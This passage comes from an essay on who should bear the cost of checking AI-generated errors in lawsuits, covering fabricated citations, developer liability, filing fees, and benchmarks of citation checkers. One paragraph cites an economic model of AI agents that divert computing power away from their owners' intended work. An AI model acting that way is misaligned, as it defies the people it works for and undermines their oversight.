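The model also does not settle who should be liable in a lawsuit. The company in the model is the "deployer", or whoever puts the AI to work. In *Mata* that was the law firm, and in the Nippon Life dispute it was arguably Dela Torre. The model supports charging OpenAI only to the extent that OpenAI, rather than the user, decides what the system does. OpenAI more plausibly does so when an agent researches, drafts and files a document with little supervision.

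More checking is not always an improvement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from the work their owners want. If all firms in the model spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. The model does not include courts, but it gives a reason not to judge a liability rule by the amount of checking it produces.

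### Objections to charging the developer

One objection to making developers pay is that they see only what the user types. OpenAI could not read the court's file in Dela Torre's case, and a developer cannot check a draft witness statement against what the witness saw. Users also edit what they receive. The objection is weak for fabricated authorities, because a developer can have its system look up every citation before displaying it. It is weaker still when the user has described the problem, as Dela Torre allegedly did when she told ChatGPT that her case was closed. But if knowledge of users' chats makes developers liable, they will have a reason either to monitor legal conversations closely or to avoid seeing them at all.

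Making the developer liable can also make users careless. A filer who knows that OpenAI will pay for an invented case has less reason to spend $750 looking for it. The filer is the last person who can catch the error before it costs the opponent anything, so losing the filer's check could outweigh the benefit of a large improvement in the model.

People without lawyers could lose more. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that they brought half of all new federal appeals in 2025. It also quotes Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, who thinks AI on balance opens the legal system to people who would otherwise have no effective access to it. The order Nippon Life wants could end much of that help in Illinois.

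A developer might withdraw the help without any such order. Suppose a chatbot's work on one person's case produces $2,000 of benefit overall, imposes an expected $300 of costs on opponents, and earns the developer $20. The help is worth providing, but a developer that has to pay the $300 loses $280. The developer could raise its price, but many people who cannot afford a lawyer could not afford the increase either. This is the under-supply problem in reverse, because the developer receives only part of the benefit of helping, so making it pay for all of the harm leads to too little help.

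Causation is also hard to prove. Dela Torre had asked her lawyer about reopening the case before she consulted ChatGPT, so she might have filed something anyway. Nippon Life answers that someone with no legal training and injured hands could not have filed so much alone. That may be true of the volume, but the court would still have to guess what she would have done without the chatbot. If she had written ten documents by hand, at the same average cost to the insurer, Nippon Life would still have spent about $34,000 of the $300,000.

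Even showing which system wrote a document can be difficult. Nippon Life relies on matching formats and symbols, and on the fact that ChatGPT gave the same false citation when asked about *Carr v. Gateway*. An opponent would have struggled to identify the right developer to sue in *Ayinde*, where the barrister said she had not knowingly used AI, or in *Noland*, where the lawyer used several programs.

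### *Walters v. OpenAI* and terms of use

An earlier case shows how a court may treat a developer that warns its users. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

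In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had suffered no loss and had not shown that OpenAI took less than reasonable care. The court refused to treat releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself.

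The Georgia decision helps developers less than it first appears to. The user who received the false statement checked it and did not pass it on, so nobody else had to spend money on it. In a lawsuit, the error reaches an opponent who has seen no warning and has to respond. The ruling also concerns defamation, which depends on how a reader understands a statement, and it does not bind the federal court in Illinois.

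OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, shortly before Dela Torre's first motion, required users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. They also capped OpenAI's liability to a user at $100 or the user's fees for the previous year, whichever was greater. A user who pays $20 a month and has to pay an opponent $3,000 could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI. Such terms can settle how the developer and the user split the cost, but Nippon Life never agreed to them, so they cannot by themselves defeat its claim.

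Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI first banned tailored legal advice in its terms on October 29, 2025, and treats the change as a sign that OpenAI had known about such use and allowed it. A court may reject that inference. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar a party from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault, because allowing it would discourage precautions. The ban also doesn't protect anyone if the chatbot still drafts motions on request.

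Legislation could create a clearer claim. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* mentions a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. But an opponent who has to answer motions written by a chatbot is not a user and would need a separate right to recover.

### Warranties and insurance

A law firm can ask for better terms than a consumer gets. Bloomberg Government's commentators advise companies to seek promises about safeguards, rights to audit the supplier, and indemnities (agreements to cover specified losses), though they say these may not be available.

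Sellers of legal research tools have made some promises in their advertising. When LexisNexis launched its AI assistant in 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A linked citation leads to a real document, so the claim covers whether the source exists but not whether it supports the point it is cited for.

Buyers could judge a tool's reliability better from an enforceable warranty than from an advertisement, because a warranty is cheap to offer only if the tool is reliable. Suppose a vendor promises $1,500 for every brief in which its tool inserts an invented case. The promise would cost the vendor an average of $15 a brief if this happens in 1% of briefs, and $300 if it happens in 20%.

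The money would still go to the filer, and would reach the opponent only if a court first made the filer pay, which the court in *Gharavi v. Google* declined to do. If a court orders the filer to pay and leaves it to recover the money from the vendor, the opponent does not have to prove which program failed.

Insurance could cover losses that neither a user nor a small developer can pay. Catalini and colleagues suggest that companies running highly autonomous AI should have to carry insurance or hold capital in proportion to the possible harm. They warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the worst risks of very advanced systems. They also warn that insurers cannot price even ordinary risks without standard incident reports and auditable records. Losses from court filings are small enough to insure, but insurers don't know how often to expect them because nobody has measured how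 many AI-assisted filings contain errors.

Full insurance would make filers less careful, just as developer liability can. In the earlier example where others detected 30% of errors, spending $750 on checking was worthwhile only if the filer had at least about $5,263 at stake. A policy that left the filer to pay only the first $1,000 of a loss would remove its financial reason to check, unless the insurer raised the premium after a claim or required proof of checking.

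### Sharing the cost

The developer and the filer can both prevent errors, so a good rule gives each a reason to act. The $5 million of engineering in the earlier example comes to $50 a brief, and the figures for errors, checking and harm are unchanged. The comparison here assumes that someone eventually finds every remaining error and traces it to the right developer. The table shows who acts under each rule and the total expected cost per brief, for a filer who can pay in full and for one who can pay at most $500.

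| Who pays for an uncaught error | Filer can pay in full | Filer can pay at most $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filer | Filer checks: $1,050 | Nobody acts: $6,000 |
| Developer | Developer improves the model: $3,650 | Developer improves the model: $3,650 |
| Half each | Both act: $980 | Developer improves the model: $3,650 |
| Developer if it skipped the improvement, otherwise filer | Both act: $980 | Developer improves the model: $3,650 |

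When filers can pay, making the developer liable as well saves only $70 a brief, and putting the whole cost on the developer is much worse than leaving it with the filer. Developer liability matters most when the filer has no money, because the filer then has little financial reason to check under any of these rules.

The equal split works only because the engineering is cheap. If it cost $100 a brief instead of $50, no percentage split would make both the developer and the filer act. The developer would improve the model only if it bore more than 83% of the loss, but the filer would stop checking once the developer's share passed 78%. The rule in the last row would still work, because a developer that skips the improvement has to pay for everything.

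That rule needs a standard that a court can apply without a long dispute over engineering. One candidate is a requirement that the system look up every citation before showing it to the user. Pierga quotes Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes on AI, who argues that OpenAI was at fault for building a system with no point at which it refuses to give legal advice. A court could test for that too, but a developer could meet this broader standard only by turning away many people whom ChatGPT helps.

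The citation standard would do little for Nippon Life, because OpenAI would pay only for the work of exposing *Carr v. Gateway* and the insurer would still bear nearly all of its $300,000 in costs. To shift more of that cost to OpenAI, a court could order Dela Torre to pay first and make OpenAI cover whatever she could not, up to a limit. Users who could pay would still have a reason to be careful. But the poorest users would become the most expensive for OpenAI to serve, which would give it a reason to stop helping them with lawsuits.

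## The view that checking should be central or charged for at entry

If the filer, the opponent, the loser or the developer has to pay for checking, somebody must decide who owes what, usually after the work is done. A court could avoid much of this by acting when documents are filed. It could check each document itself, once, at public expense, or it could restrict filings by charging a fee, taking a deposit or limiting how much each person may file.

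### Checking citations when a document arrives

Lawyers in most American courts file through an online portal, which could check that the cases cited in every brief exist. Software would extract each citation, look it up in a database of decisions, and compare the case name and number. If it found no match, the portal would return the brief to the filer to correct or confirm the citation before the opponent received the brief.

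In *Mata*, a check at filing would have stopped the brief on March 1, 2023, before Avianca's lawyers spent any time looking for the cases. Comparing case names matters because several of the fake citations gave the page numbers of real cases.

Checking each brief once, at the portal, also avoids duplication. If a lookup costs $50 a brief, three defendants and a judge's clerk who each run it spend $200 in total, while one check at the portal costs $50. The portal check covers minor citations that no opponent has a financial reason to examine. It also continues after filers have become careful, whereas opponents stop checking once they no longer find errors.

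Taxpayers would pay for central checking, even though filers could have used a free lookup themselves. The software is cheap, but following up its warnings may not be. If it wrongly flagged one genuine citation in a hundred, about a third of briefs with forty genuine citations would produce at least one false warning. If court staff investigated each warning, taxpayers would be funding part of the filer's research. Returning the warnings to the filer keeps the public cost low but gives careful filers some extra work.

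An existence check also misses real cases that a brief misdescribes, and filers whose briefs pass could become less careful about describing cases accurately. Suppose 20% of unchecked briefs contain a fabricated authority and another 30% contain a misdescribed case. As before, the filer's own check costs $750 and catches 95% of errors, others detect 30% of those that remain, and an uncaught error does $12,000 of harm. The portal catches every fabricated authority and lets the filer remove it without penalty.

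| Rule | What the filer saves by checking | Does the filer check? | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No portal check, $6,000 penalty | $855 | Yes | $1,050 |
| Portal check, $6,000 penalty | $513 | No | $3,650 |
| Portal check, $9,000 penalty | $770 | Yes | $980 |

With the portal check and the lower penalty, the filer no longer risks paying for fabricated authorities, so reading the cases is no longer worth the $750 to them. But for a filer who would never have checked, the portal reduces the total from $6,000 to $3,650. At the lower penalty, the portal therefore helps overall only if fewer than about 47% of filers were checking before. Raising the penalty for misdescribed cases above about $8,770 makes reading them worthwhile again, at least for filers who can pay the penalty.

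### Florida's verification rule

Several local courts in Florida had begun requiring filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their documents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred these requirements from June 15 and replaced them with one statewide rule that leaves the checking to the filer.

Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers lawyers and self-represented litigants, whether or not they used AI. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge may reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case, or order payment of costs and lawyers' fees, among other sanctions.

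The wording of Florida's rule makes a violation easier to prove than under Rule 11. The rule requires good grounds for a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but does not qualify the statement about authorities in this way. A judge who finds that a case does not exist need not decide how much research would have been reasonable. The amended rule also has no 21-day period for withdrawing an error. It lists lawyers' fees as a possible sanction even when the judge acts on their own initiative, so an opponent could receive money for an error that the court found.

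"Accurately cited" is less clear. It plainly rules out a wrong page number, but lawyers can argue about whether it also rules out a correctly numbered case that does not support the point.

UNC Law Library sees the amendment as a sign of how much work false citations create for court staff. The justices mentioned the risks of AI and the need for uniform rules, but not staff time. The rule gives staff no help in any case, because a judge who wants to know whether a signer's statement is true still has to look up the cases or rely on the opponent to do it.

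### Arbel's case for expanding the courts' capacity

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants courts to use AI to handle more cases. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), he cites an estimate that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States each year. If AI helps even some of the people with these problems sue, he thinks the number of lawsuits could double.

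Judges and legislatures have responded to surges in lawsuits by adjusting what Arbel calls "legal thermostats", rules that make it harder to sue or to win. In 2007 and 2009, for example, the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to describe facts that make their claims plausible, partly to limit the cost of discovery. Arbel cites research finding that the change had little effect on filing except among self-represented plaintiffs. He fears that this pattern will repeat, and that people who get into court with AI's help will find that their rights have shrunk.

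More money alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Arbel calculates that redirecting the entire American civil legal aid budget, about $2.7 billion, would increase the federal courts' $9.4 billion budget by only about 30%. He proposes instead that courts use AI to summarize documents, extract important passages and answer questions about the file, while judges continue to decide cases. He thinks rules requiring people to disclose AI use are hopeless, because nobody can reliably detect AI-written text and nearly everyone will soon be using it. Florida has banned local disclosure rules, which is consistent with his view.

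Arbel's proposal would save judges' time more than opponents' money. Nippon Life would still have had to answer Dela Torre's motions, no matter how quickly the judge could read them. A summary may also repeat a fabricated case unless the system looks up the citations. If courts decide motions faster, people may file more of them.

Arbel says readers should consider his central claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years. The AI-related rise in claims at Australia's Fair Work Commission is early evidence for his forecast, but it comes from a single institution.

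### Why a fee wastes less than a hurdle

Economists generally prefer to discourage an activity with a fee rather than with a requirement that makes people do extra work. Suppose 1,000 people are each considering a lawsuit. A court could demand a more detailed complaint, which costs each plaintiff $1,000 to write and each defendant $1,000 to answer. If 400 of those people expect to gain less than $1,000 by suing, they don't sue, and the other 600 cases require $1.2 million of extra work.

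A $1,000 fee keeps the same 400 people away without requiring the paperwork. The 600 who sue are no better off than under the paperwork rule, but the public receives $600,000, which could pay for judges or checking. The English rule, by contrast, tends to raise what both sides spend on cases that go ahead.

AI strengthens the argument for a fee, because a chatbot can write a polished complaint for almost nothing but cannot reduce a $1,000 fee. Arbel compares the work of writing a complaint to "proof of work", a method that some digital currencies use to keep out cheats by making participants do a lot of computation. Someone with a strong claim should be more willing to do the work than someone with a weak one. Now that a chatbot can do it, the requirement no longer separates strong claims from weak ones, and defendants still have to answer the complaints.

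Filing fees in the United States range from under $100 for some small claims to over $400 for a federal civil case. A federal plaintiff pays once, when the case begins, and can then file motions without charge. In the earlier example of a $50,000 claim, another AI-written submission was worth filing if it improved the plaintiff's chance of winning by 0.002 percentage points. With a $200 fee for each submission, it would have to improve her chance by 0.4 points. The fee would have to be $2,000 to make her take full account of what the defendant spends on answering. The defendant would still bear that cost unless the court passed the money on.

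A fee is the same for an accurate brief as for a false one, and it excludes people according to their wealth. Arbel calls fees a "crude lever" for this reason. He rejects the reply that someone with a strong claim can borrow the money, because poor people have trouble borrowing and would still owe the debt if they lost. Courts can waive fees for people who cannot afford them, as American federal courts do, but a waiver might well have covered Dela Torre's motions too.

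Length limits ration reading time without charging anyone. Arbel doubts them too, because writing briefly takes skill and AI can easily condense a long document. I think the second point favors the limits, because if a litigant uses a chatbot to cut a brief from fifty pages to ten, the opponent has forty fewer pages to read. But a limit on each document does little if a litigant can file as many documents as she likes.

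### Deposits and permission to file

A refundable deposit costs a careful filer much less than a fee. The filer pays when submitting a brief and gets the money back unless the court finds a fabricated authority. Suppose 20% of unchecked briefs contain one, the court's software finds 95% of them, and the filer can look up the citations beforehand for $50. A filer who skips the lookup loses 19% of the deposit on average, so a deposit above about $263 makes the lookup worth its cost. Misdescribed cases are harder to detect and take longer to check, so the figures in the table imply a deposit of more than $8,770 for those, which few individuals could afford.

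Even a small deposit is harder on some people than on others. If the court holds $300 for six months, a law firm that borrows at 8% a year pays $12 in interest. Someone who has to borrow at 10% a month pays $180, and someone who cannot borrow may be unable to file. Waiving the deposit for poor litigants solves this but removes the deposit's main advantage over a fine, which is that the court already has the money.

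British employment tribunals use a more selective deposit. If an allegation has little reasonable prospect of success, the tribunal can require the party making it to deposit up to £1,000 to continue, after asking what they can afford. If the allegation later fails for substantially the same reasons that led to the deposit, the money goes to the other side as compensation. Most litigants don't have to pay a deposit, but a judge has to assess an allegation before requiring one.

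Courts can also require repeat litigants to ask permission before filing. In California, the grounds for this include losing at least five cases in seven years while self-represented. English judges can make a civil restraint order against someone who repeatedly brings claims or applications that are totally without merit.

Such an order could have saved Nippon Life up to about $71,000 by requiring permission for each of the 21 motions that followed Dela Torre's motion to reopen, given the company's average cost of about $3,400 per filing. The judge would still have had to read her requests, and the order would have come too late to prevent the first motion. It would do even less about careless lawyers, since few of those Pfefferkorn studied appeared more than once.

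### How curl dealt with false reports

Organizations outside the courts have more freedom to experiment. One is the project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and it spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. For several years, over 15% of the reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as the project received many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

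Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several remedies before ending the payments. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better.

The payments ended on January 31, 2026. Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports instead, but thought international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and that a fee would discourage some people who had found real flaws. By February 25, reports had fallen substantially, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne, a commercial platform, to GitHub, so some people may not have found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

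The workload returned, although the false reports did not. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the number of reports at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% confirmed. Asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The evidence that ending the rewards reduced false reports therefore covers only about a month.

In 2025, at most 5 of every 100 reports described real security flaws. At double the volume and the new rate, about 31 of 200 would. The number that did not would rise from at least 95 to about 169, although more of those would identify ordinary bugs. Better AI made the average report more useful but gave the maintainers more to read. The same could happen in courts if AI stops inventing cases but still makes filing cheap.

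In July 2026 curl stopped accepting security reports except from customers with paid support contracts, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as a relief for the maintainers. One report still reached Stenberg by email, and he ignored it. No new customers bought contracts to get around the closure. The flood of reports resumed afterward, and since October 26 curl has asked people to report less serious flaws publicly so that outsiders can help assess them.

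A court cannot close for July in this way. A plaintiff whose time limit expired that month could lose her claim, and someone who needed an urgent order could not wait until August. It would also be unfair for a court to keep serving only people with paid contracts. A court cannot end the reward for a successful claim either, because that reward is the compensation the plaintiff is legally owed. And while curl benefits from an accurate report, a defendant loses money to an accurate claim.

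### Conferences and archives

Academic publishing offers a closer parallel to a filing fee. In November 2025, IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 charge for each paper submitted to the joint international and European AI conference. The charge is waived for a "primary" paper, one whose authors have no other submission to the conference. A group that submits ten papers pays $1,000, while a student who submits one paper alone pays nothing.

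A court could copy this by making the first few motions in a case free. With five free motions and a $100 fee for each one after that, Dela Torre's 22 motions in the first lawsuit would have cost her $1,700, unless the court waived the fee. But authors, unlike most litigants, can take the same work elsewhere, so a drop in submissions to a conference would not show that the fee had improved them.

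The research archive arXiv, which distributes papers before peer review, has relied on restrictions rather than fees. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, links the change to how easily AI can write papers that contain no new research. The change leaves the archive with less to check but moves the work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often unpaid.

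In 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit AI output they clearly have not checked. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as an invented reference or a leftover note from the chatbot. According to 404 Media, suspended authors face a further condition on their submissions when they return. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, 2026). Courts can suspend lawyers, but they can hardly bar a defendant from answering a lawsuit for a year because she cited an invented case.

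Ma's own proposal is easier for a court to adapt. He points out that an author organizes an argument only once, while every reader who checks it has to work out its structure again. He would have researchers submit a "blueprint" with each paper, listing its claims and assumptions and linking each claim to its evidence. A court could similarly require a table that links to each cited case and quotes the passage the filer relies on.

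If each entry took two minutes, the filer would spend 80 minutes on forty citations, and every opponent and judge who read the brief would save time. A chatbot could fill in the table, but a text search of the linked case would expose an invented passage. A genuine passage would help the reader see more quickly whether the case supports the point, although the reader might still need to look at the context.

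## Which party can find which errors most cheaply

The views on who should pay rest on different assumptions about who can check most cheaply. Charging the filer makes sense if the filer has the sources at hand, and expecting the opponent to check makes sense if its lawyers will read those sources anyway. Central checking makes sense if one lookup at the court can replace several elsewhere. Each assumption holds for only some errors, depending on who can get the source, how long the check takes, what the checker needs to know, and whether the checker wants to find a mistake.

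The filer has an advantage with every kind of error because it can delete doubtful material, such as a citation, without finding out whether it is false. An opponent or judge who doubts the same material has to investigate.

### Whether a case exists

Checking whether a cited source exists costs very little. *Fighting Hallucinations* (Black) lists several citation-checking tools for lawyers, some free and one starting at $19.99 per document. For scientific papers, *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a program that checks references offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop.

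The software is also good at this task. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, with access to a legal database and web search, caught every nonexistent citation and every citation that belonged to a different case from the one named. The perfect score on nonexistent citations somewhat overstates GPT-5's ability, because the researchers made them up using law reports that do not exist, and citations invented by a chatbot usually look more plausible.

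It is harder to prove that a missing case is fake. Of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from real briefs, about 10% were missing from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database. Most of these used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the 132 genuine citations of this kind in the test, compared with 25% for GPT-5. Checkers for academic references have similar trouble. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five and found that they misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results.

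A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can settle most of these doubts in a minute. A self-represented litigant usually has no subscription, and commercial services have charged as much as $100 for a single search. The problem is smaller in Canada because CanLII, a free database, covers courts across the country. An Ontario tribunal said that checking a case took only "a simple search on CanLII".

For most citations, the filer can check at almost no cost that the source exists, sparing everyone else the work. The exception is a self-represented filer who cites a source available only in a paid database. Court staff could check that citation more cheaply, though the filer could also cite something else.

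### The shift to false quotations

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. The court gave no figures, but the shift is plausible. Filers who check at all probably start by looking up case names, which removes invented cases but leaves false quotations in place.

Software that only looked up case names would have missed all the errors the court listed in the *Fletcher* brief, for example. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, but did not identify any of the cited cases as invented. The brief cited the same Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*, for four of the quotations. It also cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction that the court in that case had upheld.

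To check a quotation, a reader needs the full text of the decision. A text search finds an exact quotation in seconds. If the search finds nothing, the reader still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a changed word in brackets or a quotation from a different case. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 95% of misquotations, even though the researchers had changed only one or two words in each. Invented sentences like those in *Fletcher* should be easier to catch.

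Here too the filer can find the errors with the least work. The lawyer in *Fletcher* could have searched for her 16 quotations in well under an hour. Instead, the judges found the errors, sent her two rounds of questions, and looked through the case summaries on three websites to test her claim that she had copied the quotations from public sources. The errors were in a reply brief, the last brief in an appeal. The other side normally has no right to answer a reply brief, so it has less reason to study one closely, and more of the checking falls to the court.

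### Whether a case supports the claim

A support check takes much longer. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and a brief cites forty cases. Looking up the names at one minute each costs $200. Finding and reading the relevant passages at seven and a half minutes each costs $1,500, the same figure as for the opponent's check in the earlier example. Finding false quotations or misdescribed cases therefore costs several times as much as finding invented cases, even if the brief contains no more errors.

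The reader also needs legal training. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant (2026)* explains that whether a decision supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. Someone without a lawyer could read the right page and still not know whether it applies. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice? (2025)*, a public defender describes AI answers from Westlaw and LexisNexis that sound reasonable but cite cases for principles that aren't in them. The defender discovered the problem in one answer, about temporary insanity in Missouri, only by reading the case.

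The filer can usually do this check faster because it read the case while researching the brief. But a filer that took the citation from a chatbot has not read the case, so it loses much of the cost advantage it had in the earlier example, though it still has the advantage of checking first.

The opponent has more motive than the filer to find errors. A filer wants the cited case to fit and may accept a loose match, while the opponent is looking for a mismatch. The opponent's lawyer will also read any case that matters to the outcome. A judge has the training, has no stake in the answer, and must read the decisions that a ruling will rely on, but reads them only after both sides have spent their money. Neither the opponent nor the judge has much reason to read a case cited on a minor point, so only the filer is likely to check it.

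### How well software does support checks

The most detailed test of support checks is *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026). Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either replaced the case with a different one or changed only the page number. He then gave 14 versions of AI models the text of the cited source, or just the cited page if the citation gave one, and asked whether it supported the claim.

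Nearly all the models caught at least 93% of the substituted cases when the replacement came from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept any page that discussed the right subject. In one example, the claim was about how courts should read statements in context, but the page described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the page and paraphrased a sentence that was not on it. For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave a similar explanation, asserting that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. A lawyer who reads only the explanation could easily believe it.

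A wrong page number is only a proxy for a misdescribed case, and some of the altered citations may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested misdescribed cases more directly, and GPT-5 caught 83% of them.

False alarms determine how much work the software saves. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% of Verma's wrong page numbers and wrongly flagged 12% of valid citations. In a brief with forty good citations, it would raise about five false alarms. Examining them would cost about $180 at seven and a half minutes each, compared with $1,500 for reading everything, but the cheaper check would miss about one wrong page in six. When Verma told the model to look for the claim on the exact page, it caught 89% of the errors but wrongly flagged 19% of valid citations.

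The balance varies by tool. In Liu and colleagues' test, about 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with 76% for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model. But Claude Code caught only 63% of the errors. An opponent who wants to find a few clear errors with little effort would prefer Claude Code, while a filer who wants a clean brief would prefer GPT-5. Neither test includes the stronger models released later in 2026, which may well do better.

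### Legal research tools since 2024

A filer's need to check also depends on how often its research tool is wrong. The best-known figures are from *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial legal research tools in 2024. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%.

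The 17% to 33% range is no longer a good guide to these products, although UNC Law Library still quoted it in June 2026. *LLRX's Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors (2026)* describes the 2024 study as outdated and the tools as much better, though they still produce some invented material. It also shows that LexisNexis replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations.

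In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about American law. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as the lawyers. But the study did not include Westlaw or Lexis, and its overall score combined accuracy with other qualities.

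Liu and colleagues measured false citations by asking eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT to draft 92 legal documents. About 25% of citations from the early models were nonexistent or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best model of mid-2024 and rose again to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with forty citations would contain between two and three false ones on average, not counting misquotations.

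These results do not form a trend. *From Process to Evidence (2026)* points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly and test different tasks, so each describes particular products at one point in time. At least some lawyers still trust these tools too much. *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

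### What VEX-Bench measured

The clearest measurement of the gap between writing and checking costs comes from outside law. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) asked seven AI models to write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance, either by inventing an article or by distorting a real one. It used seven prompting methods, for a total of 5,880 attempts. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web to check the articles' claims.

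| Model that wrote the article | Cost to write | Cost to check | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.6 cents | 169 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.7 cents | 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.5 cents | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 cents | 17.9 cents | 12.4 |

Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Checking cost from 15 to 22 cents, while the cost of writing varied more than thirtyfold, so the largest ratios mainly reflect how cheap some models are to run. The agent could not settle some claims because they would have required an expert or private data.

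The ratio does not apply to legal briefs. A legal citation identifies a particular decision, whereas a false news story rarely includes a source that readers can check. Looking up the decision can be free, so checking whether a case exists may cost less than writing the sentence that cites it. Checking whether the case supports the claim is relatively more expensive than checking news, because a lawyer has to read the passage and take responsibility for the conclusion. At the rates used above, that costs $37.50 per case, about 200 times what the agent spent on a whole article.

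A high ratio also would not show who should do the checking. Huang and colleagues compared the cost of writing with the cost of checking, but finding the least-cost avoider requires comparing one checker with another. None of these studies measured how long a filer, an opponent and a judge's clerk each take to check the same brief. That experiment would be fairly simple to run, and would be more useful for deciding who should check than another benchmark of AI models.

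### Facts that only one side knows

Some factual errors are obvious to one party but very hard for the others to spot. The brief in *Fletcher* claimed that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion. Bridgecrest, a lender the plaintiff had sued, had served one itself, so it could recognize the mistake immediately. One of the invented quotations was attributed to Bridgecrest's own brief. The opponent can find errors like these far more cheaply than anyone else, and it has every reason to point them out.

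More often the filer's side has the knowledge needed to find an error. In the English assault case where a police officer used Copilot to write a victim's statement, the mother could have corrected the draft in a few minutes. An opponent who doesn't know what she knows has to request records or question the witness, which can cost thousands of dollars and still leave the matter in doubt.

But a filer may gain from leaving such an error uncorrected. Requiring witnesses to read and confirm their own statements costs little, but it works only if false confirmations carry a penalty. If neither side knows the truth, the cheapest checker is whoever can get the relevant record, such as a party's own bank statements. Recordings and images can be even harder to check, because even the person who supplies them may not know whether they are genuine.

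### What a filer can supply

The filer can reduce everyone else's costs by showing where its support comes from. The table of links and quoted passages described earlier takes 80 minutes to make, which would cost $400 at $300 an hour. If the table cuts a reader's time per citation from seven and a half minutes to three and a half, it saves each reader $800. That exceeds the cost of the table even with a single reader, and two opponents and a clerk would together save $2,400.

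Page references are the simplest way to help a reader check a citation. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 case, *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, in which a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations without page references. However, free databases often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that AI agents retrieved in Liu and colleagues' tests had no page numbers or no usable text. A quoted passage is more useful than a page number to a reader without a subscription, who can find the passage in any copy of the decision.

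A filer with a subscription can usually attach copies of the sources at little cost, which helps an opponent who cannot get past a paywall. But copies can be fabricated, like the ChatGPT-written excerpts in *Mata*, so a link to an independent database is safer where one exists.

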